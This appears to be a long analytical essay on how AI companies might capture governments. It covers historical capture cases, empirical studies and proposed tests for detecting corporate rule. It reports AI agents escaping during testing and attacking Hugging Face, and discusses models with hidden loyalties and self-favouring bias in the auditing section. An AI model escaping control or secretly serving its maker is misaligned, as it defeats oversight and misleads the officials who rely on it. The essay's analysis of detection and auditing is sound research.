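The scenario is an illustration, and much of it depends on AI that can replace nearly all human work. Hadshar said that if AI had stopped improving at the time of the interview, she would have worried only about moderate concentration of power, of a kind seen before in history. She also thinks citizens could gain power, because millions of people each have a little influence now and AI tools might help them organize faster than any majority has before. That would raise *w*, but the model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

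Some safeguards against companies could also make governments more dangerous. Inspectors who check AI systems for hidden loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But they would also find any loyalty that a well-meaning company had added so it could shut down its systems if a president used them to seize power. Government oversight of AI companies also gives more power to whoever runs the government.

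Past tyrannies often fell because they had rivals. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. Hadshar fears that a group with power over the whole world would face no such competition. A company that had captured only one government would still have foreign rivals, just as the governments in Washington and Kyiv that bought SpaceX's services still had to consider the war with Russia.

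### Influence and dependence

Governments may find it easier to reduce a company's influence than to stop needing its products. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed fifteen developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI development, and rated how hard each would be to reverse. He rated the influence of AI companies as reversible, but society's dependence on AI, together with public support for it, as difficult to reverse.

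Barnett expects AI companies to become richer and more powerful and to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own AI to persuade the public. Dependence on AI grows as it spreads through the economy, the armed forces and private life. Investors put large sums into data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and some people come to rely on AI companions. A government that wanted to stop further development would have to impose visible losses on all of them to prevent a danger that had not yet arrived.

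Barnett also thinks that influence and dependence reinforce each other, because a company that society depends on has more influence and can use it to deepen the dependence. The influence of AI companies may therefore be reversible only for a while. He warns that there are no clear points of no return, so a government might learn that it had waited too long only when it tried to act.

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and he asked whether governments could restrain AI development, which is a narrower question than whether a company could rule. They do fit what happened in California, where the state took away most of the Southern Pacific's political power while remaining just as dependent on trains. The state could regulate the company and keep the service because the company could not move its tracks elsewhere.

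Barnett suggests something similar for AI. Ideally, governments would halt the training of dangerous new systems but let people keep using existing ones. Governments could then act against a company with less disruption, since ministries and businesses would keep the tools they already had. This approach would work less well if the company kept the only copies of its models abroad, or if older models soon became useless against newer threats.

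### California sues OpenAI

A lawsuit against OpenAI is testing whether a state can use its formal authority against a leading AI firm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

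In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. He alleges that an attack involving hundreds of agents lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

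OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office. Bonta disputes that it cooperated, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

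The dispute over subpoenas matters most for the state's real authority. Bonta has the legal right to investigate, but OpenAI has the records and the people who understand them. George Stoneman had the same trouble with the Southern Pacific's account books in 1880. Bonta has a large legal staff, however, and a judge can order a company to hand over documents. If the court enforces the order, the state can find out what the company knows. If OpenAI can delay for years, its models will have changed several times before anyone outside the company understands the ones that escaped.

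The fines alone would probably not restrain OpenAI. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he named, the total would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would directly affect the company's work.

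The suit, like Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, is good evidence that the company does not control the officials it faces. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June. The allegations also raise a difficulty for any company that hoped to rule through its AI, because it could not count on its agents to control a government if it had lost control of them more than 80 times.

### Force, substitutes, voters and time

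As long as people carry the weapons and follow lawful orders, a formal government is a serious threat to a company that rules through it. The company could lose its position in a day if a court ruled against it and the police enforced the ruling. This would change if the company's software controlled the weapons and determined whose orders they followed. Courts and elections could go on, but nobody could make the company comply with the rulings or results.

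Even a government with loyal soldiers needs another supplier, or some way to run the company's systems itself. If the replacement takes too long, a president may decide not to switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping a supplier does a president 2 units of harm a month through disrupted services until a replacement is ready, and that independence brings her 1 unit of benefit a month after that. Over a four-year term, a replacement that takes seven months would bring 14 units of harm and 41 of benefit, while one that takes three years would bring 72 units of harm and only 12 of benefit. A president who thinks only about her own term would switch if the replacement took less than 16 months, and would otherwise leave the problem to her successor.

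Voters can change that calculation if they know who is making the decisions and are angry enough to reward a president who accepts the consequences. Californians knew which railroad set their freight rates, and South Africans could read the Guptas' emails. An AI company could be harder to identify as the source of a policy, especially if journalists and judges used its products to investigate. Voters might also know the company was responsible and not mind, like the contented voters in Hadshar's scenario.

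South Africa took about nine years to get rid of Zuma and the Guptas, and California took about thirty to break the railroad's political machine. Both could fail several times and still succeed because their opponents did not become much harder to remove in the meantime. A government that depended on a fast-improving AI system might find each attempt harder than the last.

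## Which political systems are most exposed

Voters, courts and rival politicians in California and South Africa had repeated chances to act against whoever had captured the state. Some political systems offer fewer chances, and some make it easier for a company to gain influence. No AI firm has ruled a country, so any claim about which states are most exposed has to be based on how other companies have influenced governments.

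### A survey of 3,600 firms

The best comparative evidence comes from the former communist countries, where new private companies and new governments developed at the same time. In the summer of 1999, interviewers for the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development met managers or owners of more than 3,600 firms in 22 countries. *Capture al Estado, capture el día* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2001), the Spanish version of *Seize the state, seize the day*, uses their answers to measure state capture.

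The survey asked managers how much six practices had affected their business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal court rulings and commercial court rulings; the misuse of central bank funds; and illegal donations to parties. A country's capture index is the average share of firms that reported a significant effect. In Russia, the six shares ranged from 24 to 47 percent, giving an index of about 32.

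A separate question identified "captor" firms, which said they made private payments to officials to influence the content of laws or rules.

| Country | Civil liberties (1 is most free, 7 least) | Capture index | Captor firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2.0 | 7 | 4% |
| Latvia | 2.0 | 30 | 14% |
| Armenia | 4.0 | 7 | 7% |
| Russia | 4.0 | 32 | 9% |
| Azerbaijan | 4.3 | 41 | 24% |
| Uzbekistan | 6.0 | 6 | 2% |

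Capture tended to be worst in partly free countries. The curve that best fits all 22 countries includes the terms 0.336*x* − 0.044*x*², where *x* is the civil liberties score, so it peaks at 0.336 ÷ (2 × 0.044), or about 3.8. Hellman and colleagues suggest that a little freedom lets companies act for themselves before the press and civic groups are strong enough to punish politicians for selling favors. In Uzbekistan and Belarus, the state still dominated the economy, and there were few private firms to capture it. But the curve explains less than half of the variation, and Latvia and Armenia don't fit it at all.

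Most of the high-capture countries had privatized quickly and built courts and regulators slowly. In *State Capture in Transition*, a statement for South Africa's inquiry, Hellman and Kaufmann add that the winners from such partial reform fought to keep it partial. For AI, this suggests that governments will be easier to capture if they adopt the technology faster than they learn to inspect it. A researcher could test that by comparing countries' AI contracts with their audit rights and technical staff.

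Capture paid well where it was common. In high-capture countries, captor firms' sales grew by 31.1 percent over three years and other firms' by 8.3 percent. In low-capture countries captors did worse than others, growing by 13.0 percent against 20.9. After adjusting for differences such as size and industry, Hellman and colleagues estimated a captor's advantage in growth, in percentage points, as

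−23.2 + 119.9 × *C*,

where *C* is the country's capture index written as a fraction. The advantage is zero when *C* is about 0.19. In Russia a captor could expect to grow about 15 points more than a similar firm, and in Hungary about 15 points less. The estimate is rough, and officials may also have demanded money from firms that were already growing fast. An additional test designed to deal with that problem gave similar but less certain results.

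A clean government therefore seems to offer some protection, because a company that tries to buy laws there is likely to waste its money. But a dominant AI firm would not look much like the captors in this survey. Most captors were new companies with insecure property rights, and 73 percent of those in high-capture countries complained of unfair barriers to competition. Large, established firms with market power more often shaped rules without paying anyone. Hellman and colleagues call these firms "influential", and of the 343 firms that were captors or influential, only 21 were both.

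Influential firms also grew faster than others, and unlike captors, they did so whether or not capture was common in their country. Low corruption may therefore do little to stop a company whose power comes from its size and its access to officials. The survey included few of the region's biggest private business groups, so it provides only weak evidence about such companies. Hellman and colleagues warned that one powerful monopoly might capture more of a state than several weaker firms competing to bribe it.

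### Democracies and their many vetoes

Rich democracies can be more exposed than their low levels of ordinary bribery suggest. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) presents an index of state capture for 172 countries and finds that capture is more prevalent than traditional corruption in high-income countries. The gap is especially wide in the United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary. The index relies on indirect measures, so it is better for spotting patterns than for ranking similar countries.

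Privately funded campaigns give companies a legal way to influence politicians, though AI firms' spending in the 2026 American elections had mixed results. Frequent elections increase politicians' need for money, but they also repeatedly remove politicians whom companies have supported. Hellman and Kaufmann report that post-communist countries that changed governments more often made much more progress toward a market economy. That finding concerns economic reform, so it is only indirect evidence about capture.

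Dividing power among many institutions makes it harder for a company to pass laws it wants but easier for it to block laws it dislikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law needs the approval of two legislative chambers, a president and a court, and that a company has a 30 percent chance of controlling each one. If the chances are independent, the company has a 0.3⁴ chance of controlling all four and passing a law it wants, which is less than 1 percent. To block a law, it needs to control at least one of the four, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent.

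Such a system protects well against a company that wants to govern, since governing requires a steady stream of favorable decisions, but poorly against one that wants the government to leave it alone. The protection also depends on the institutions being independent of one another. If one disciplined party controlled all four, or if all four relied on the same slanted AI adviser, the company's chance of passing its law could rise from under 1 percent to as much as 30 percent.

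### China and Ant Group

In a one-party state, a company that won over the top leadership would not have to persuade an opposition party or an independent court. But that leadership can also destroy the company's influence without anyone's permission.

On October 21, 2020, China's securities regulator gave final approval for the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial technology company behind the payment app Alipay, according to The Business Standard's *Events leading up to China's clamp down on Jack Ma's business empire*. The sale would have raised a record $37 billion. A few days later, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticized the country's financial regulators in a speech. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing two days before trading was due to start, saying that Ant "may not meet listing qualifications or disclosure requirements", Fortune (2020) reported.

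Regulators then made Ant restructure as a financial holding company and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.75 billion for antitrust violations. By January 2023 Ma had given up most of his voting rights and no longer controlled Ant, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Ant Group abandons IPO plans as Jack Ma cedes control* (2023). Zhang, in *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*, dates the end of the crackdown to July 2023, when regulators fined Ant nearly $1 billion. The crackdown also hurt Tencent, Meituan and Didi.

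Hundreds of millions of people used Alipay, but their dependence on it did not protect Jack Ma. The app kept working while he lost control of Ant, the company behind it. A government that can separate a service from its owner has much less to fear from the owner's threats. China could do this because Ant's staff, offices and customers were mostly within its reach, as a Chinese AI firm's would be.

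There were financial reasons to regulate Ant, so the speech may not fully explain what happened. The case also involved a founder who challenged the authorities in public, so it is weaker evidence about a company that praises the leadership while quietly shaping the information its officials receive. A leader who has silenced independent critics has few ways to notice that his briefings are slanted. The party also needs its technology companies. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of business leaders that included Ma. Even so, the ruling party commands the army and can replace a company's owner, so a firm would have to deceive it or win it over completely.

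### Samsung and the South Korean presidency

South Korea is a rich democracy where one business group, Samsung, accounts for roughly a fifth of exports. In 2015 its heir, Lee Jae-yong, needed shareholders to approve a merger of two Samsung companies that would strengthen his control of the group. The state pension fund owned a large stake and voted in favor. Courts later found that Samsung had bribed Choi Soon-sil, a confidante of President Park Geun-hye, partly by providing horses for Choi's daughter, a competitive rider. A former health minister went to prison for pressing the pension fund to support the merger.

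The scandal broke in 2016 and led to huge protests. Parliament impeached Park, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017. Lee received a five-year sentence that August, but an appeals court released him six months later. After a retrial, he returned to prison in January 2021 with a two-and-a-half-year sentence and left on parole that August. A year later, President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him, which lifted a ban on his working for Samsung. The government said it wanted his help overcoming an economic crisis.

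The institutions that Samsung had paid to influence were strong enough to remove a president and jail the company's leader twice. But the government then pardoned him because it thought the economy needed him. Polls suggested that most South Koreans supported the pardon. Many of them worked for Samsung or its suppliers, or owned its shares, so this looks like public dependence, the third lever in the thesis about AI firms.

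Samsung's size may not be the whole explanation. Yoon pardoned the chairman of Lotte, a much smaller group, on the same day, and South Korean presidents often pardon politicians too, including Park. In a separate case, courts acquitted Lee of fraud over the merger, and the Supreme Court upheld that verdict in 2025. Samsung had sought help with the merger but never had the final say over the country. The South Korean case suggests that a company's dominance can lead to lighter punishment even where courts are independent. Researchers could test whether dominance is the reason by comparing sentences and pardons for executives of large and small companies convicted of similar crimes.

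### Small states and foreign suppliers

Most countries have no frontier AI firm. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered governments help with data centers and adapting ChatGPT to local needs. It also asked partners to invest in the company's American infrastructure. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, with plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. Estonia had separately arranged to give secondary school students a version of ChatGPT.

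These deals create different kinds of dependence. The Emirates can bargain because they have money that AI companies want, as well as land and electricity for their data centers. Estonia could move its students to another chatbot with some inconvenience. A poor country that ran its tax office on one foreign company's models would be in a much weaker position, especially if it could not afford engineers to replace those models.

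Albania has gone furthest, at least on paper, in giving software from foreign companies a seat in government. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella a cabinet minister and promised that it would make public contracts "100% incorruptible". The national information technology agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

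Albania's constitution, however, requires ministers to be human, and DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the presidential decree formally made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister". DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions. In August 2026, the government still had not fully explained how it would oversee contracts, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

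In December 2025 prosecutors moved against eight people, including the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella (Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*). They accuse senior officials of rigging contracts for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts. Nobody has accused Microsoft or OpenAI of steering Albania. The immediate danger is that local officials who control Diella could use its reputation for neutrality as cover for corruption.

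A supplier's influence could grow if Albania carries out its other plans. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* describes 83 AI assistants that would each help a member of parliament by summarizing debates the member missed and suggesting responses. If all 83 used the same model, one company's software would advise a large part of the legislature.

A company may also behave worse abroad than at home. *Far From Home* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2002) found that foreign investors may worsen state capture and kickbacks in badly governed transition economies. This fits the idea that companies adapt to the governments they deal with, so a company's good reputation at home offers limited reassurance to a weak foreign government that buys from it.

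Countries that are larger markets for a technology company have more protection from it. *The Technopolar World* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a student report from Columbia University, argues that a foreign government's power over technology companies depends on features such as its country's wealth and population. One of its examples is Brazil, whose Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's social network X in August 2024 for defying court orders. X gave in, and the service returned in October. A country with three million people could also have blocked X, but Musk would have lost much less by staying away.

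### If AI paid the government's bills

Hadshar worries that a government funded by AI companies would have less reason to look after its citizens. Oil states are a precedent because their governments can use oil revenue to buy support or pay for police without taxing their people. Political scientists call such states rentier states. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that AI could have a similar effect.

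Suppose a government raises 90 units of revenue from citizens and 10 from an AI company. It would lose 9 if citizens withheld a tenth of their taxes and 10 if the company left, so it has about equal reason to fear both. If citizens instead paid 40 and the company 60, the same tax strike would cost the government only 4, while the company's departure would cost it 60. A shift like this could make a government less dependent on its citizens and more dependent on one company.

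Studies disagree on whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. If AI revenue works the same way, it should do the most damage where courts and elections are already weak.

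AI could be worse for a government than oil in one respect. Most oil states own their oil reserves, which cannot be moved, whereas an AI company owns its models and may be able to move them to another country. Ireland has a mild version of this problem, since about ten companies, mostly American, pay more than half of its corporate tax. When the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple in 2016, the Irish government joined Apple in challenging the order, and they lost in 2024. Irish democracy stayed healthy throughout, but the government clearly put a high value on keeping large companies happy.

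### Home states and foreign customers

The states most exposed to ordinary capture seem to be partly free ones with new private wealth and weak courts, but none of the leading AI firms is based in such a country. The home states that matter most are the United States and China, and neither is clearly more exposed. An American firm has more legal ways to influence politicians and block laws. A Chinese firm has fewer, but if it gained a hold over the leadership, no independent court or opposition could challenge it.

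Among the firm's foreign customers, a small, poor state with one supplier and few engineers is more exposed than a large market such as Brazil. It is probably also more exposed than the firm's home state. A small state like this cannot seize the company or arrest its executives, and blocking the service may hurt it more than the supplier. Ukraine was in this position with Starlink, even though it had its own army.

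A company would gain little from ruling a small customer country, and the company's home government could interfere at any time. The US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026, for example, also cut off customers abroad. A country that depends on an American AI firm therefore also depends on the American government. If Washington used a firm's systems to pressure a foreign ministry, the ministry might mistake this for corporate rule.

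## How rule through a captured government could be recognized

A ministry that follows an AI supplier's advice may be under the supplier's control, or it may think the advice is good. The two cases look the same from outside, because in both the minister signs the order, parliament debates it and the courts apply it. Officials who believe that AI will make their country rich will do much of what an AI firm wants without pressure.

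The difference would show when officials disagreed with the firm, but such disagreements may be rare or private. Good evidence about them has often come out by accident. Collis Huntington's letters about bribery and Congress became public because his late partner's widow sued the railroad's owners. Even after the Guptas' emails leaked, the Zondo Commission needed four years to finish its work.

### What would count as proof

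Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic must show that an industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest, so the critic must first define the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one way is to use the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency ignores its own law, as California's first railroad commission did, but not when the company helped write the law. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, notes that Carpenter treats capture of legislation and capture of agencies as separate types with separate indicators. A critic of a law needs another measure, such as what voters have repeatedly supported or economists' estimates of the law's costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these measures.

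Showing who benefits from a policy is not enough to prove capture. The economist George Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who wins and who loses. Roger Noll, another economist, warned that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss compare weak claims of capture to convicting a son of murdering his father because the neighbors heard them arguing.

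Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in factories. Once the large textile companies had paid to meet the limits, they stopped asking the government to change them. An economist concluded that the companies wanted to keep the rule because it made starting a competing business expensive. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule may have survived because American policies are hard to change, or because the public liked it.

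They admit that requiring proof of intent may cause researchers to miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are much more common. The requirement is sensible for accusing a company but risky for deciding when to take precautions, because a government that waits to see a company's private letters may no longer be able to replace the company by the time it does. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of capture that don't depend on proof of intent.

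### Counting tactics in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 mechanisms by which AI companies can influence regulation. They include lobbying, bribery and hiring former officials, but also exaggerating what a product can do and complaining in public about unfair rules. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

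Experts had collected 25 of the articles for their relevance to the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. The count therefore partly reflects what journalists chose to cover and who chose the articles, not just how much companies lobbied.

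The labels also required a lot of judgment. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. One researcher thought that a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and a German defense company amounted to economic coercion of the German government. The other disagreed, and they dropped the label after discussing it. They resolved the other disagreements through discussion or left the label out.

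One of the 27 mechanisms is a government adopting the industry's framing of an issue. This could be a sign of capture, but a government that sincerely agreed with the industry would do the same.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still urge governments to treat capture as an emergency, which may be right but does not follow from the counts. Their list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

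### Following the contracts in Hungary

Contracts are better documented than conversations. In *From corruption to state capture*, Fazekas and Tóth studied more than 53,000 contracts, worth over €11 billion in total, that Hungarian public bodies awarded between 2009 and 2012. They scored each contract's corruption risk from 0 to 1, based on warning signs such as a single bidder, an unpublished call for bids or a very short deadline. A single bid was 21.2 percent more likely when companies had five days or less to bid than when they had more than 20 days.

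Fazekas and Tóth identify state capture by looking for groups of public offices and companies that repeatedly sign contracts with one another that carry a high risk of corruption. They do not count corruption as capture if it is scattered at random, even if it is widespread. By their measure, about 60 percent of the organizations they studied were partly or fully captured, both before and after a change of government in 2010. Under the new government, which had centralized much of the administration, the riskier organizations moved closer to the center of the contracting network.

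The 60 percent figure sounds more alarming than the scores behind it. In 2009 and early 2010, "fully captured" organizations had an average risk score of 0.55, while "partly captured" ones averaged 0.30 and "clean" ones 0.27. The partly captured group differed from the clean one mostly in that its scores varied more from contract to contract. Companies with political connections scored 0.011 higher than those without, a small difference but one unlikely to be due to chance.

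The scores also don't show whether companies control politicians or politicians control companies. Fierăscu (2017) treats Hungary as a case of political capture and argues that theories of state capture pay too much attention to business.

When used to look for capture by an AI firm, this method could flag the wrong supplier. SpaceX might look suspicious for being the only bidder on a launch that no other company could carry out. The $1 deals that the US government signed with several competing AI companies would probably look harmless, even if agencies later found it hard to stop using the products. Fazekas and Tóth acknowledge that their score mostly detects outright corruption and a lack of competition, and misses more sophisticated methods.

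### Whose preferences become policy

Another approach is to ask whose wishes governments carry out. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy, asked between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support for each change among Americans with middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years.

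Support from each group, taken separately, predicted what the government did. When Gilens and Page put all three groups into one statistical model, the estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, and many journalists reported that America was an oligarchy.

Bashir (2015) showed why that conclusion was shaky. Affluent and average citizens mostly wanted the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Even after a correction for survey error, the correlation between their preferences was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bashir created artificial data in which average citizens had an effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. Gilens and Page's method still estimated the effect of average citizens as essentially zero in over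 20 percent of trials. In the real data, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent when the two disagreed. Gilens and Page published a response.

Peter Enns has since raised a different objection, and discussed it with the statistician Andrew Gelman in a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (2026). Gilens's earlier work focused on policies that income groups disagreed about. Enns argues that this choice created a misleading pattern through Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the full data disappears or reverses in part of it.

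An example adapted from a reader's comment on Gelman's post shows how. Suppose officials give equal weight to the rich and the poor. One policy has the support of 30 percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich, and another has the reverse. Both average 50 percent, so they are equally likely to pass. A researcher who looked only at these two policies would find that support among the poor made no difference, and might conclude that officials ignored them. By the same reasoning, officials would be ignoring the rich too. The researcher would see the mistake after adding a policy that 80 percent of each group supports and one that only 20 percent of each group supports, because the first would be more likely to pass.

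Gelman still thinks the rich have more influence, and Enns agrees that influence probably rises toward the very top. But both say data on the top 10 or 20 percent can't show what the truly rich get. Such data show even less about one company. Surveys also tend to cover proposals that people are already debating, so they miss non-decisions.

### Tests based on disagreement

An investigator trying to find out whether an AI firm rules should look for occasions when the firm and the government wanted different things. Five tests would help: whether the government has forced the firm to accept a serious loss, whether it could replace the firm in time, whether officials back down when the firm objects, which proposals are dropped before a vote, and whether the firm's models are biased toward it.

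False alarms are a serious problem because rule by a company is presumably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies rule 5 out of 100 governments, and that a warning sign appears in 80 percent of those 5 and 20 percent of the other 95. The sign would appear in 4 company-ruled governments and 19 others, so a government with the sign would have only a 17 percent chance of being ruled by a company. A second, independent sign that was equally accurate would raise the chance to 46 percent. In practice the signs may not be independent, since widespread enthusiasm for AI could produce several at once.

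A firm that never faces serious penalties may have captured the government, or it may have obeyed the law and given nobody a reason to punish it. Fines, court orders, canceled contracts and export restrictions are mostly public, so an investigator can compare them with the firm's revenue and check whether the firm fought them.

A new regulation can also give false reassurance that the government is independent. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. If complying with a rule costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, while a rival with $100 million loses half, so the large company might welcome the rule. A rule is better evidence of independence if the firm opposed it and it left the firm with less money or freedom.

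**Replacement time.** An agency should be able to say how many months it would need to switch to another supplier, and what would stop working in the meantime. Contracts and software lists provide some of the answer, but a drill in which an office spent a week using a competitor's model, or no AI model, would provide more. Stead and Hobbs warn that a society may become dependent on AI either because it can't function without it or because the alternatives have disappeared, and a drill would help reveal both problems. A long replacement time would not indicate rule by the supplier if the supplier had never used its position to demand anything.

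American agencies usually have to publish the regulations they propose and consider public comments on them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did. The study found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to control what regulators know. But it didn't examine how the agencies responded to the comments or what companies told them in private.

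A scholar named Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule from a lawsuit. An investigator should therefore count changes to the text rather than citations of the company's comments.

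Officials should change course when a company points out a real mistake, so a change after an objection may be a false alarm. It would be more suspicious if they ignored equally good objections from universities or smaller companies, or if they reversed themselves after a private meeting and gave no reason. Official diaries can help reveal such meetings, and economists have used them to count Timothy Geithner's meetings with bankers.

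**Missing proposals.** Legislatures publish the history of each bill, and researchers can count how many die in committee. Most bills fail whether or not a company opposes them. A 95 percent failure rate among bills that an AI firm opposed would mean little if 93 percent of similar bills that it didn't care about also failed. Bills that nobody dared to write won't appear in the records, so researchers would have to interview legislators and their staff to find them, as Matthew Crenson did with local leaders in his work on air pollution.

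### Auditing the supplier's models

The remaining test is whether a firm's models favor the firm, which investigators can check by experiment. An auditor could ask a model 1,000 times to choose between two equally good bids for a contract, attaching the name of the model's maker to one of them at random each time. A neutral model would pick the bid with its maker's name about 500 times. Chance would rarely move that count by more than about 32, the square root of the number of trials, so a model that picked its maker's bid 560 times would almost certainly be biased. In an audit with only 100 trials, chance could easily produce 56 such picks.

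Auditors could apply the same method to tasks where a supplier's interests are less obvious, such as summarizing studies on AI regulation or forecasting what a new law would cost. They could compare the answers with those of rival models and human experts.

A biased result could still be a false alarm about capture, because the model may have picked up the bias from articles that praised its maker, without anyone at the company intending it. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the audit would then have found a benefit to the company but no intent. The agency would need to fix the bias either way, because its officials would be getting slanted advice.

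Hidden loyalties are much harder to find. Stead and Hobbs name AI systems with specific loyalties as one way for someone to gain power suddenly. Such a model might behave normally in every test and act for whoever it secretly serves only in rare situations the auditor hadn't thought of. A clean result therefore shows only that the auditor found nothing under the conditions tested.

Auditors could learn more if they could also examine how the company trained the model, who was able to change it, and what happens inside it when it produces an answer. They would have to confirm that the agency uses the version they examined, and repeat the audit after each update. They should not depend on the company for their pay or for tools they cannot get elsewhere.

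Agencies can also test their staff by putting deliberate errors into some of the AI's drafts and counting how many the staff catch. This would give a rough measure of *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model, the chance that an official knows enough to decide for herself. A low catch rate would clearly indicate a problem, whereas a low rate of rejected drafts could mean that the drafts are good.

### The United States in December 2026

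The federal government is a good subject for these tests because so much of its recent conflict with AI suppliers was public.

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has it imposed a serious cost? | It excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work and forced it to withdraw two models for about two and a half weeks | Yes, on Anthropic |
| Could it replace the supplier in time? | The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, but NASA had no ready substitute for SpaceX's Dragon in 2025 | Depends on the supplier |
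| Do officials back down when a firm objects? | Defense Secretary Hegseth kept his demand for "any lawful use" after Anthropic refused it | No, in that dispute |
| Do proposals disappear before a vote? | Eleven AI bills cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor by mid-September | Yes, but the cause is unclear |
| Do the models favor their makers? | No public audit of the versions that agencies use | Unknown |

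The results are strong evidence that Anthropic does not rule the United States. They are weaker evidence about its competitors, which gained business when the Pentagon dropped Claude. A government controlled by one company might punish that company's rivals, so an investigator has to run the tests separately for each firm. Nothing in the public record suggests that a competitor arranged Anthropic's exclusion.

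The administration has been gentler with other companies. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that it dropped or halted enforcement in hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing, and that it stopped investigating whether Meta had misused people's financial data for advertising. This might be a favor to the companies, or it might reflect a general dislike of regulation. Researchers could more easily tell which by comparing how the government treated similar cases against companies with and without ties to the administration.

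President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is the policy that comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. A critic could argue that the Senate had already stated the public interest that year, when it voted 99 to 1 to let states keep enforcing such laws. The order moved policy toward what many AI companies wanted.

But some senators may have disliked the length of the ban or its supporters' decision to attach it to a budget bill, so the vote is an imperfect guide to the public interest. There is also no proof that the companies caused the order. Moss and Carpenter concluded that capture varies in degree and has more than one dimension. A government could therefore give in to AI companies on state laws while defeating one of them over military contracts. An inquiry would need the drafts of the order and the administration's messages with the companies to establish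 whether that happened here.
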